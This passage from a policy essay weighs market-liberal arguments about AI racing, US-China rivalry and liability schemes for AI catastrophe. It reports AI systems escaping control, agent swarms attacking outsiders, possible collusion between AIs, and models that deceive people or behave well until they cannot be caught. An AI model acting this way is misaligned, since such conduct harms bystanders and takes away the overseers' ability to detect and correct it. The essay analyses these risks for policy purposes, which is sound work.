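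### Hanson's case against a sudden leap

The balance would also fail if one system pulled far ahead of the others within days. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. Yudkowsky thought that a small team might find a few deep insights and build an AI that improved itself until it was more capable than the rest of the world combined. People in the field call such a jump "foom".

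Hanson replied that intelligence consists mostly of knowing many useful things. Most innovations are small and come from all over the economy, and firms constantly buy and copy each other's. A car company, for example, does not invent its own steel, glass and roads. To overtake everyone, a single project would have to produce improvements faster than the rest of the world combined. No firm, city or country has ever done that, although many use their own products to improve themselves. Hanson did expect machine intelligence to transform the economy, possibly very fast, but with many competing groups advancing together.

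The technology that arrived partly supports each of their views. Modern models absorb enormous amounts of written knowledge and require a worldwide supply chain to build, which resembles Hanson's picture. But they learn by a fairly simple general method, whereas Hanson had praised a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, in a post called "I Heart CYC". The competitors have also stayed close to one another. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their models' escapes about a week apart, and Amodei now writes of "a sizable number of actors" who can build powerful AI.

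Hanson's argument holds only if ideas spread faster than the leader can exploit them. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead and AI capability, on some measure, doubles every year. The leader's AI is then about 1.2 times as capable as the runner-up's. If AI begins to automate its own research and the doubling time falls to a month, the same three-month lead makes the leader's AI 8 times as capable as the runner-up's. If the doubling time falls to a week, the leader's AI is more than 8,000 times as capable.

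Whether a three-month lead is safe or decisive depends on the speed of AI research, which *Pacing the Frontier* warns may soon increase. Rivals can catch up by hiring the leader's staff or studying its products, but they learn less from a company that keeps its best model for its own use. Amodei's proposed waiting period would help Hanson's argument, because a company could not run through a dozen doublings while its rivals were still on the first.

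### Whether safety sells

Ball expects customers to demand well-aligned AI. By the end of 2023 he had concluded that language models seemed easier to align than people, and that developers would have a commercial motive to keep improving them and would personally care about doing so. He also describes two cases in which developers got alignment wrong. In 2024 Google released a model that could not say whether the conservative writer Chris Rufo was better or worse than Hitler. In 2025 xAI told its model Grok to be edgy and not to worry about political correctness, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

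Markets are good at punishing failures like these because anyone could see them, they embarrassed the seller at once, and customers could immediately switch to another chatbot. Customers are worse at noticing faults they enjoy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered people too much, and by its own account it had trained the model partly on users' approval ratings. Customer demand helped cause the problem, though complaints also got it fixed within days.

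Ball's argument therefore holds only if customers can recognise a misaligned system, suffer from its faults themselves, and are free to leave. He makes his bet only "for the foreseeable future", and his own example shows how customers might lose that freedom. He imagines a model, Claude 10, so deeply embedded in American infrastructure and large organisations that people can hardly picture life without it. Anthropic then trains Claude 11 on data that make this dependence plain. Customers in that world would have much less power to punish a failure, because they could not switch the system off.

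The other two parts of the condition are already in doubt. The agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked outsiders, who were not customers and so had no subscription to cancel. A model that a company uses only for its own research has no customers. Buyers also don't seem to have asked for much proof of safety. Thorbecke, writing about China's AI industry, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. Only 3.6 per cent of them, about 31, came with a safety report from the developer.

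Chinese developers have since become more careful. Tencent published an 81-page report on its latest model that included outside tests for extreme risks, DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether one of its systems could escape human control, and Moonshot weakened its newest model's hacking abilities. Thorbecke attributes the change to the debate abroad and to growing pressure at home, where officials are planning legislation. She also argues, as Ball would, that a company can't please investors with products too dangerous to deploy.

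Amodei and his co-founders tested the idea by setting up Anthropic, partly to show that a careful company could succeed commercially and draw its rivals into a "race to the top". Amodei now writes that commercial incentives can also spur a race to the bottom, and that dealing with the risks fully will take a slower pace as well as more safety work. Anthropic did succeed commercially, so his experience suggests that customers will pay for safety, but that their demand is not enough to keep development at a safe pace.

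### Why a firm races when the world loses

Free-market economists have long accepted that market prices leave out some harms. Hayek wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that prices do not reflect the harm from factory smoke and noise. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that a polluter and its neighbours can sometimes resolve such problems by private bargaining if transaction costs are low. Eight billion people cannot bargain with an AI company over a small chance of disaster, so by Coase's own reasoning private bargaining would not work here.

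In a hypothetical case, racing earns a company $10 billion but adds a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost the company $100 billion and everyone else $900 billion. The company's expected cost is $2 billion, so racing leaves it $8 billion better off. The world's expected cost is $20 billion, so the world is $10 billion worse off. The company therefore races, even if nobody who works there is malicious or mistaken about the risk.

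With these figures, racing benefits the world only if it adds less than a 1 per cent chance of disaster, but it benefits the company as long as it adds less than 10 per cent. The market fails when the added risk is between those two numbers. Someone who thinks the added risk is 0.1 per cent can accept this reasoning and still support the race, so nobody can settle the dispute about competition without some view of how dangerous AI is.

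Suppose there are two such companies, A and B, and that a disaster caused by either would cost the other 100 of the 900. Their behaviour depends on whether the extra 10 comes from new business or from the rival.

| Source of the extra 10 | Who is affected | Both hold back | Only A races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New business | A | 0 | +8 | +6 |
| New business | B | 0 | −2 | +6 |
| New business | Everyone else | 0 | −16 | −32 |
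| The rival's customers | A | 0 | +8 | −4 |
| The rival's customers | B | 0 | −12 | −4 |
| The rival's customers | Everyone else | 0 | −16 | −32 |

If racing creates new business, both companies profit when both race, and neither wants a truce. If racing only moves customers from one company to the other, both are worse off when both race than when both hold back. Each still does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 8 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and loses 4 instead of 12 if its rival races. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Companies in this position may sincerely ask for a rule that binds them all while continuing to race, which is one way to read Altman's and Musk's quick agreement with Amodei. In the Council on Foreign Relations commentary *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin warns that the companies' competing incentives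 could make a slowdown unlikely.

Adding companies usually adds risk. If ten of them race and each adds a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18 per cent. More competitors may also mean smaller prizes. If racing is worth 20 in total and ten companies share it equally, each gets 2, which just covers its expected loss. But a start-up worth only 20 cannot lose 100, so its expected loss is 0.4, and it still gains by racing for a prize of 2. This is unwelcome to anyone who values competition, because a single large monopolist would have more of its own money at stake. A market liberal can reply that a monopoly over powerful AI has dangers that the example leaves out.

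Safety can also earn money. If customers will pay a careful company a premium of 5, racing still brings a net gain of 3, so the company races. It stops only if the premium exceeds 8. A premium of 12 would be enough if every customer could tell a careful company from a careless one. If only half of them could, the premium would shrink to 6 and racing would be profitable again. So someone who shares Ball's faith in customers has a good reason to want outside evaluators who publish their findings. A company would also hold back if it had to pay for everyone's losses, which is the idea behind liability and compulsory insurance.

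Techno-optimists can point to another externality, which favours speed. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations create, and consumers get most of the rest. If the company in the example kept as much as a fifth, its 10 would come with another 40 for the public, and the race would leave the world 30 better off, reversing the conclusion. However, a company that holds back for six months only delays the public's 40, so the sum should include only the value of getting those benefits sooner. That value might be large for a cure but is close to nothing for a slightly better chatbot.

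### When the competitors are machines

Even a healthy market among AI companies would not guarantee that their AIs kept competing with each other. Adam Smith observed that people of the same trade seldom meet without the conversation ending "in a conspiracy against the public". AI systems might conspire more easily than merchants. Cartels tend to break up because members secretly cheat, but programs that could inspect each other's code would find cheating harder to hide. Many of the competing AIs would also be copies of the same model, with the same aims.

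The swarm of agents in the Hugging Face incident worked together against targets outside the company, but they all came from OpenAI, so the incident is weak evidence that systems from different companies would collude. Developers could also make collusion harder by training systems separately and rewarding one for reporting on another.

Competition could cause people to lose control without any conspiracy, even though it was supposed to prevent that loss. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills those roles better and more cheaply, every firm and ministry has a reason to hand a little more work to it, and those that refuse fall behind.

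The shift could be large even if nobody got poorer. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of national income and grow by 2 per cent a year, while income from AI and other capital grows by 30 per cent. After ten years wages are 22 per cent higher, but their share of income has fallen to 12 per cent. After 20 years it is about 1 per cent. Workers might live very well by then, but politicians might no longer need their money or fear their strikes.

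Market liberals answer that people who own shares in AI companies would get richer as wages became less important. Hanson added in a 2009 post, *Prefer Law to Values*, that people keep the peace through law rather than shared values. Workers refrain from killing retirees for their savings because the laws that protect retirees also protect everyone else. Machines that relied on contracts and courts to deal with each other would hesitate to break those laws to rob humans.

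This argument gives people a good reason to want AI systems inside the legal order. But young workers expect to need the same protection when they grow old, whereas no AI expects to become human. Legal systems have also often protected some groups and excluded others. Dickens observes that liberalism has done little for animals, and that no realistic future includes a personal superintelligence for every factory-farmed chicken. Once people no longer had anything the machines needed, their position might be closer to the chicken's than to the pensioner's. Dickens also warns that many AIs with different goals could fight wars or threaten torture to get their way, and such conflicts could kill bystanders even if no side won.

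### The race with China

Governments compete too, and many market liberals think this rivalry rules out restraint. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen calls China winning global dominance in AI the greatest risk of all. Cowen makes a similar argument in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, published by The Free Press in March 2026. According to its summary line, governments are tempted to slow AI down, but "unfortunately, our enemies won't."

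According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), Cowen sees military competition over technology as a permanent feature of modern history, and thinks space weapons, hypersonic missiles and lasers would pose comparable threats without AI. He thinks the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down or nationalised the industry. Private companies built the strongest models, even in China, and governments have a bad record with advanced software and can't match salaries of tens of millions of dollars. He wants private firms to accelerate while citizens stay suspicious of their own government. Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026) quotes his closing worry that the country with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". When a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered "Not much" in a later column for The Free Press.

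Cowen's argument is strong if the proposal is for one country to stop alone, and some people who sympathise with a slowdown agree with him on this point. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but explains why a slowdown by one country would not work.

The value of a lead is harder to judge. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) deny that the rivalry is a race and argue that it does not excuse officials from weighing costs and benefits. Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, reports that the economist Jason Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas and regards AI that goes rogue as a shared problem. Some of the loudest warnings about China also came from people who had a financial interest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*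 describes how Palantir and Scale AI invoked China while pressing for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

The appeal to China also fits badly with the other replies to the case for caution. If Hanson is right that no project can leap ahead, and Ball is right that intelligence does not bring control, then a country that falls a few months behind should be able to catch up. But if a few months could decide who rules the world, then premise 2 (such an AI could gain decisive power) and the fear of a system that nobody controls both look much stronger. A middle position is possible, because a modest lead in hacking or drones could win a war without making anyone all-powerful. Anyone who holds it must show that a delay of two or three months would lose that lead.

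Advocates of caution mostly want both countries to slow down together, with each able to check on the other. Suppose a government would gain 30 if it raced in secret without being caught, and lose 20 if its rival caught it and started racing again. With a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, the government would gain 5 on average by cheating. At 60 per cent it would gain nothing, and at 70 per cent it would lose 5. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation, but they do have to catch violations before the cheat has gained too much.

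Some Cold War arms treaties were broken and others were kept. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly built the largest germ-warfare programme in history. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side inspect the other's bases, and together they destroyed 2,692 missiles. Limits on AI would be easier to verify than a ban on biological weapons but harder than a ban on missiles, because large data centres are hard to hide but an improved algorithm fits on a memory stick.

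Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. For example, an inspector might read a company's records, a cryptographic proof might show that a computer ran a certain program, or a device might log what the chips are doing. Shih and colleagues say the methods differ in maturity and need more research and testing, so a treaty signed now would have to rely partly on tools that do not yet work well.

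Diplomacy between the US and China has advanced slightly. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an arms-control agreement. He described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, restrained only by money and physics (Ferguson, 2026). Chen (2026) reports in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that by September the two governments were preparing their first official talks devoted solely to AI since Trump's return to office.

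Later that month they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com printed the two official texts side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The texts match almost word for word, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

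Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and according to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action, which Thorbecke calls "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation". He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

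None of this limits how fast anyone may build AI, so Cowen's prediction has held up so far. It has not been tested much, because Washington has not offered to slow down in return. When Amodei called for pacing in September, Beijing denounced the idea as fearmongering and a "Cold War playbook", and the White House also pushed back, according to Goertzel (2026) in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*.

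But the Chinese government has its own reasons to worry. Its AI safety framework, revised the same month, now explicitly covers the loss of human control. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that AI systems that improve themselves will require international cooperation. Thorbecke thinks a party obsessed with control has little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked. These concerns make an agreement conceivable and weaken the claim that China will race ahead whatever the danger.

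### Accepting machine successors

Most defenders of competition argue that people would benefit from it. A few accept that machines may replace humans if machines do better. Verdon and a co-author who posted as Bayeslord took this position in e/acc's principles, which they published in 2022. They drew on the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and use up more energy. They saw life, intelligence and capitalism as successive results of this tendency, and wanted civilisation to follow it by using ever more energy and spreading to the stars. They expressed no particular loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence. Other members of the movement just want cheap power and fewer rules, and many expect people to thrive alongside the machines.

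Even if England's hypothesis is true, it isn't a basis for deciding what to want. People put out forest fires, for example, even though fires use up energy quickly.

Hanson reaches a similar conclusion with a better argument. In essays written in 2023, he argued that much of the fear of AI is partiality, the habit of siding with one's own kind against others. People of a thousand years ago would have hated many things about the present, yet few people now wish their ancestors could have prevented it. Even without AI, human descendants would keep changing until they too seemed alien. Because AI systems come from human work and writing, Hanson regards them as descendants as well, and calls them "mind children", a phrase he borrows from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Anyone who accepts strange biological descendants but rejects artificial ones has to explain the difference.

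One difference is that children normally take over after their parents have grown old, and the parents have usually chosen to have them. People now alive would lose decades of life if a superintelligence killed them in 2035, and calling it their descendant would not make up for that. Hanson's argument is much stronger for a slow change over centuries, in which people live out their lives, choose how many children to have and perhaps merge with machines. Many people who fear AI could accept that future, which differs from the catastrophe that caution is meant to prevent.

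Impartiality does not settle the question in favour of the machines either. Someone who gave equal weight to every being's interests would count eight billion deaths as an enormous loss. They would also want to know whether the successors had any interests at all, because a galaxy of efficient machines that felt nothing would contain nobody to benefit. No one yet knows how to tell whether an AI feels anything.

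Libertarians object more simply that people own their lives, and that no one may take those lives for the sake of a more productive user, whether a neighbour, a state or a machine. Techno-optimists who welcome replacement also have a problem, because their best evidence is that technology has made human lives longer, richer and healthier, and that isn't a reason to want a future without humans.

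## Liability, insurance and the right to impose risk

Libertarians agree that nobody may kill a person to make room for a machine. They find it harder to say whether people may do things that will probably kill nobody but could. Drivers and airlines expose strangers to a small chance of death every day, and few libertarians would stop them. An AI company that accepts even a small chance of extinction imposes that risk on everyone alive, and hardly any of them have agreed to it.

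### Nozick on risky acts

The philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known modern defence of the minimal state, treats each person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. Risk is a problem for this view. Natural-rights thinkers hold that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, so they can't excuse a small chance of killing someone by saying that the expected harm is trivial. But if every such chance violated somebody's rights, nobody could drive to work. Nozick admits that he has no principled way to decide which risks violate rights.

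He considers three rules for a risky act. Society could forbid it, allow it as long as whoever does it compensates the people it harms, or allow it only if that person compensates everyone who bears the risk, whether or not any harm follows.

Forbidding every risky act is too strict, because people could be punished for pure accidents and society would lose the benefits of mines and railways. It is often impossible to get consent first, because nobody knows in advance who will get hurt.

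Nozick finds several faults in a rule that lets people harm others as long as they compensate them afterwards. Suppose a stranger tells a man that he may break his arm next month and that, if he does, he will pay $2,000, which fully covers the injury. The man will still spend the month in fear. If the law allowed such attacks, everyone would live in fear, and nobody would compensate the people who were frightened but never attacked. The attacker would also keep the whole gain from the exchange, since the victim gets just enough to break even and has no chance to bargain for more. Finally, some injuries cannot be compensated, so allowing them only on condition of compensation amounts to banning them.

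Extinction is the clearest example of such an injury, so the second rule fails and leaves only a ban or advance payment to everyone at risk. Nozick suggests that advance payment might be the next best thing for deaths in general, though he expected it to be enormously cumbersome. He also discusses a simpler idea from the legal scholar Charles Fried, who thought people would agree to swap ordinary risks, as when each person puts up with other people's driving in return for the right to drive. AI companies can't easily make this argument, because billions of people may use their products but very few will ever train a frontier model and impose a matching risk.

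Nozick thought the people who forbid a risky act sometimes owe compensation to the person they stop. A man with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive loses something that nearly everyone else has, and he might never have hurt anybody, so those who gain safety should help pay for his taxis. They owe nothing to a manufacturer who must give up an unusually dangerous process but has other profitable work. An AI company that could sell its current models but not train a superintelligence would be much more like the manufacturer.

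Many stricter libertarians think Nozick conceded too much. The economist Murray Rothbard warned that once people may use force against "risky" activities, "the sky is the limit". Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, largely agrees, and would let people use force against aggressive acts, such as a robber breaking into a house, but not against acts that merely make aggression more likely, such as several known robbers meeting for pizza. Training an AI seems closer to the robbers' meeting, since nobody at the company means to attack anyone. Yet Warren accepts killing a mad scientist to save the world, and concedes that the idea of aggression would not obviously justify prohibitions on drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. If the advocates of caution are right, frontier AI is a dangerous science experiment, so Warren's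 rule does not clearly settle whether it may be prohibited.

Pollution has troubled libertarians for the same reason: it does a little harm to a great many people. Sobel argues in *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* that full ownership of one's body, taken literally, would forbid lighting a fire without the consent of everyone the smoke might reach. Zwolinski (2014), in *Libertarianism and Pollution*, reviews attempts by Nozick, Rothbard and Eric Mack to avoid such conclusions and finds none entirely successful. Caplan adds in his *EconLog Book Club* that a factory owner and a neighbour will each call their own emissions reasonable, and that libertarian principle offers no clear way to decide between them.

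Strict liability, which makes people pay for harm they cause even if they were careful, offers a practical way round the problem. In *Pollution Externalities*, a 1982 article in the Cato Journal, Lewin recommended it over having economists weigh the social costs of pollution. It lets people act without permission but holds them responsible for the results, so it ought to suit market liberals who agree that competing firms impose an externality when they race. Buterin also favours liability. However, liability cannot compensate anyone for extinction, because no one would survive to collect.

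### Payment before the risk

In 2023 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants a halt to frontier AI, argued that libertarians could oppose the AI companies without making an exception to their principles. His first example is a neighbour whose factory puts lead dust in the air a child breathes. A libertarian can bill the neighbour for the damage. If the damage might exceed what the neighbour could pay, he should have to carry insurance. Otherwise he keeps the profits if things go well and leaves other people to cover the losses if they don't.

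Ordinary insurance would be useless against extinction because nobody would be left to make a claim, and any insurer would sell a policy for next to nothing. Under Soares's "apocalypse insurance", the AI company instead directly pays the people whose lives it endangers before it takes the risk, in effect paying for permission. The size of the payment depends on the chance of disaster and the value of what would be lost.

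US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion.

| Chance of extinction | Payment to each person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 10 cents | $800 million |
| 1 in a million | $10 | $80 billion |
| 1 in 80,000 | $125 | $1 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $80 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $800 trillion |

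The largest technology companies spend more than $80 billion a year on data centres, so one of them could pay the $80 billion charge for a one-in-a-million risk. Nobody could pay the $800 trillion charge for a 1 per cent risk, which is nearly seven years of world output, so requiring a company to pay it before starting amounts to a ban. Even a company with a trillion dollars to spend could not afford a risk above 1 in 80,000. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is for all AI over a decade, but if one company's next model accounted for a thousandth of that risk, the company would owe more than $8 trillion.

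These figures are probably too low for the larger risks. Economists get the $10 million mostly from small risks, such as the extra pay workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs. Someone who takes $1,000 for an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death would not agree to certain death for $10 million. Many people would refuse $100,000 for a 1 per cent chance of death, and some rich people would refuse any sum. A libertarian who insists on real consent would have to let a single refusal stop the project. Setting a price on behalf of the people who refuse departs somewhat from libertarian principle.

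A techno-optimist can object that the bill leaves out the benefits. If people expected cures and wealth worth more than $100,000 each, many might accept a 1 per cent risk without payment. Soares would let a company pay partly out of the value it creates. If a safer company would have produced the cures anyway, though, perhaps only the gain from having them sooner would count. Letting companies pay out of future value creates a loophole, because a company that expected to own a tenth of the future could promise to settle for 9 per cent and call the difference its payment. The promise would cost it nothing today, so it would go ahead exactly as before.

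Soares doesn't expect anyone to adopt the scheme. He would like a voluntary pact whose members refused to trade with anyone who took risks without being able to cover them, but he doubts that the world could organise one. As a last resort, he wants governments to agree on a shutdown and enforce it.

### Damages for near misses

Hanson doubts that one AI will suddenly leap ahead of the rest, but he wants a rule that would do little harm if he is right and help a great deal if he is wrong. In *Foom Liability* (2023) he points out that a takeover requires many things to go wrong together, so there should be many near misses, such as an AI that tries and fails to hide its plans, for every catastrophe. If near misses are very expensive, owners will work hard to avoid them, which should also make a catastrophe less likely.

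The owner of the AI would pay after the harm, under the strict liability that already applies to people who use dynamite or keep pet tigers, and would have to carry insurance. Hanson sets the damages with a formula:

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ

Here *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed amount on top, and *F* is a multiplier greater than 1. *N* counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

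- the AI was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people deliberately;
- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values had changed greatly;
- it fought its owner for control of itself;
- it stole other people's property.

Hanson does not set values for *M* and *F*. Suppose the harm is $1 million, *M* is also $1 million and *F* is 4. The owner owes $2 million if none of the conditions are met, $512 million if four are, and about $131 billion if all eight are. The fixed amount matters in a case like the Hugging Face incident, where the agents did little economic damage. The bill would also depend heavily on how many conditions were counted. If one lawyer found two in such a case and another found five, the first would calculate $32 million and the second about $2 billion.

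A LessWrong post also called *Foom Liability* describes how its author at first took the plan for a near-total ban on general AI, but came to prefer it to a pause, with compulsory insurance of $10 billion to $100 billion for the most ambitious laboratories. Yudkowsky thought the rule might help if the whole world enforced it.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to deal with near misses through ordinary lawsuits. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he identifies two gaps in US law. First, a victim usually has to show that the company neglected some reasonable precaution, and courts don't count a decision not to build the system as a precaution. Second, normal damages cover only the harm that happened, so a company pays nothing for a catastrophe that it risked but avoided by luck. Weil would close the first gap with strict liability,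 and he argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law should treat frontier AI as it treats dynamite and tigers. He would close the second with punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's losses.

Weil gives the example of an AI that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part, and some fall ill and sue. The company then withdraws the system. Its makers could not have been sure beforehand that the harm would be so limited, and Weil wants them to pay for the worse outcomes they risked when they trained and released it.

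In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he sets each victim's punitive award by multiplying three things:

- the expected cost of all the disasters that nobody could sue over or insure against;
- this victim's share of the harm that people can sue over;
- how closely the prevention of this kind of injury is tied to the prevention of disaster, compared with the average injury.

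Suppose the system carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, with an expected harm of $80 billion. The injuries it is expected to cause total $200 million, and one patient's injury accounts for $1 million of that, or 0.5 per cent. If preventing that kind of injury is as closely tied to preventing extinction as preventing the average injury is, the punitive award is 0.5 per cent of the $80 billion, or $400 million. If the tie is only a fifth as strong, the award is $80 million. Weil adjusts for the strength of the tie because a company might otherwise learn to eliminate minor embarrassments while leaving the serious danger alone.

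In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says that Hanson chose a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. But he thinks the eight conditions are often matters of degree and sees no good reason to weight them equally. Hanson's rule is easier to apply. Weil's is better in principle because it tries to charge for the danger itself, but it relies on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

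Market liberals should like that neither scheme requires officials to know how to make an AI safe. Both leave that to the companies, which are better placed to work it out. The schemes can work even if the companies never pay, as long as they expect to and take care accordingly.

Weil's approach depends on near misses happening before a catastrophe, or at least on companies expecting them to. An AI that behaved well until it was certain of success would produce no near misses, much like the capable delivery agent that waits until nobody can catch it. Weil concedes this and says that other policies would have to deal with such cases. The incidents of summer 2026 are mildly encouraging for his approach, because they show that at least some current systems misbehave before they are capable of catastrophe.

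### When the firm cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay what it owes. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage loses only $50 billion, so it has little financial reason to worry about the rest. Insurance can cover some of the damage, but Weil told Filan that the largest policies stop at around $10 billion, which would pay for 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. At the same rate, an AI-designed germ that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion.

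Punitive damages for near misses are meant to deter harms too large for a defendant to pay for, but the damages themselves can also exceed what the defendant can pay. Weil thinks juries' errors are acceptable as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low. That is true only if the defendant can pay every award. Suppose the right sum is $80 billion and juries are equally likely to award $8 billion or $152 billion, so the average award is correct. A company worth $100 billion would either pay $8 billion or go bankrupt paying $100 billion, so it should expect to pay only $54 billion on average.

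A 2025 proposal would make other AI companies pay the remainder (Oxford Law Blogs 2025). Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, judged from measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. US bank regulators use similar formulas to charge banks for deposit insurance. Sharing the payment would give AI companies a reason to watch each other. Lawfare carried the same proposal and recommended it partly because regulators work too slowly to keep up with AI.

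The nuclear industry already pools liability in a similar way. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute, up to roughly $16 billion in total. The Act also caps what the industry can owe, so the law has limited the liability of nuclear power, Andreessen's favourite example of a technology strangled by regulators. Free-market critics have long called this cap a subsidy. Pooling would increase the damages AI companies could pay, but there would still be a limit. If the leading companies could raise $5 trillion together, they could pay for half a million deaths at $10 million each. A careful company could also fairly object to paying for another company's recklessness.

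### Insurers and the missing probability

Weil would require companies to carry more insurance as their systems became more capable. The requirement is aimed at developers who sincerely think the danger is imaginary. The prospect of lawsuits won't deter them, but they would have to persuade an insurer, whose business depends on caution, to cover them.

The insurer would have very little data for setting a price, because it has no record comparable to the millions of accidents it uses to price car insurance. One expert might put the chance of catastrophe from a new model at 1 in 10 million and another at 1 in 10,000. If the catastrophe is valued at $80 quadrillion, the expected losses are $8 billion and $8 trillion. An insurer facing that range would probably charge a very high price or refuse. As Soares noticed, an insurer whose policy pays at most $10 billion also has no financial reason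 to care whether a disaster costs $10 billion or kills everyone. It will therefore look hardest for accidents of moderate size.

In an economic model of liability for AI products, Chen and colleagues found that society can be better off when companies have to pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents, which gives Hanson and Weil some support. But in the model, where research could specifically reduce extreme risks, liability could not produce the best result, and regulating those risks could do better. Another Lawfare article argues that lawsuits have an important but secondary role, and that regulation is preferable if only one can be used.

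In a commentary for LawAI, Weil replies that any other policy would also rest on an estimate of the risk. But a regulator can require locked doors without knowing the chance of a burglary to within a factor of 1,000, while juries under Weil's proposal would need a numerical estimate of the risk.

### Objections from makers of general-purpose tools

Market liberals also object that strict liability would punish the wrong people. Someone who sells a tool with thousands of uses can't foresee them all, and libertarians hold that the person who chooses to commit a crime is responsible for it, just as a steelmaker isn't liable for a stabbing. Developers of open models would suffer most, because they can't monitor how people use their copies or charge a fee to cover the insurance. Only large companies could afford the insurance, which would give them an advantage over small ones.

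Malo Bourgon, Soares's colleague, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that rules written for a single industry fit AI badly, because one system can both help discover drugs and break into computers. In the same testimony, published on openparliament.ca, he said liability was useful but not a solution to the largest dangers. Some people who worry about AI safety also oppose strict liability. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should*, for example, argues against it but supports fair rules about who pays.

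The comparison with steel is persuasive when a customer misuses a model. In 2025 Ball proposed protecting companies from lawsuits over customers' misuse if they met the standards of a private certifying body. The comparison is much less persuasive when the system acts on its own. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI itself was running the agents, so there was no customer to blame. A rule could hold developers strictly liable for what their systems do unprompted and leave customers responsible for their own crimes, but courts would often struggle to tell the two apart.

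Compulsory insurance raises a different objection, that it conflicts with permissionless innovation. A company that can't train a model until an insurer agrees has to ask permission, even if the insurer is private. In practice, the state would also have to stop companies that train without insurance.

### Early tests in law and insurance

No government has adopted any of the three schemes. In February 2026 Weil was still presenting his to students as a proposal, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). US courts generally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and Weil expects any change to come from legislatures. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation but doesn't require developers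 to buy insurance.

The European Union has gone a little further. A directive adopted in 2024 treats software as a product, so people injured by defective AI can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Claimants must still generally show that the product was defective, and the directive adds no liability for near misses. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposed directive on AI liability.

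Insurers have started to cover some AI risks and avoid others. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling policies for losses caused by AI tools that make mistakes or perform worse than promised. Since January 2026, new standard wording from Verisk, whose forms many American insurers use, has let them exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. The Lloyd's policies show that insurers can price a chatbot's errors when they can test the chatbot first. But an insurer that already wants to exclude ordinary AI claims is unlikely to offer $100 billion of catastrophe cover unless a law creates demand for it.

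## Government power as the greater danger

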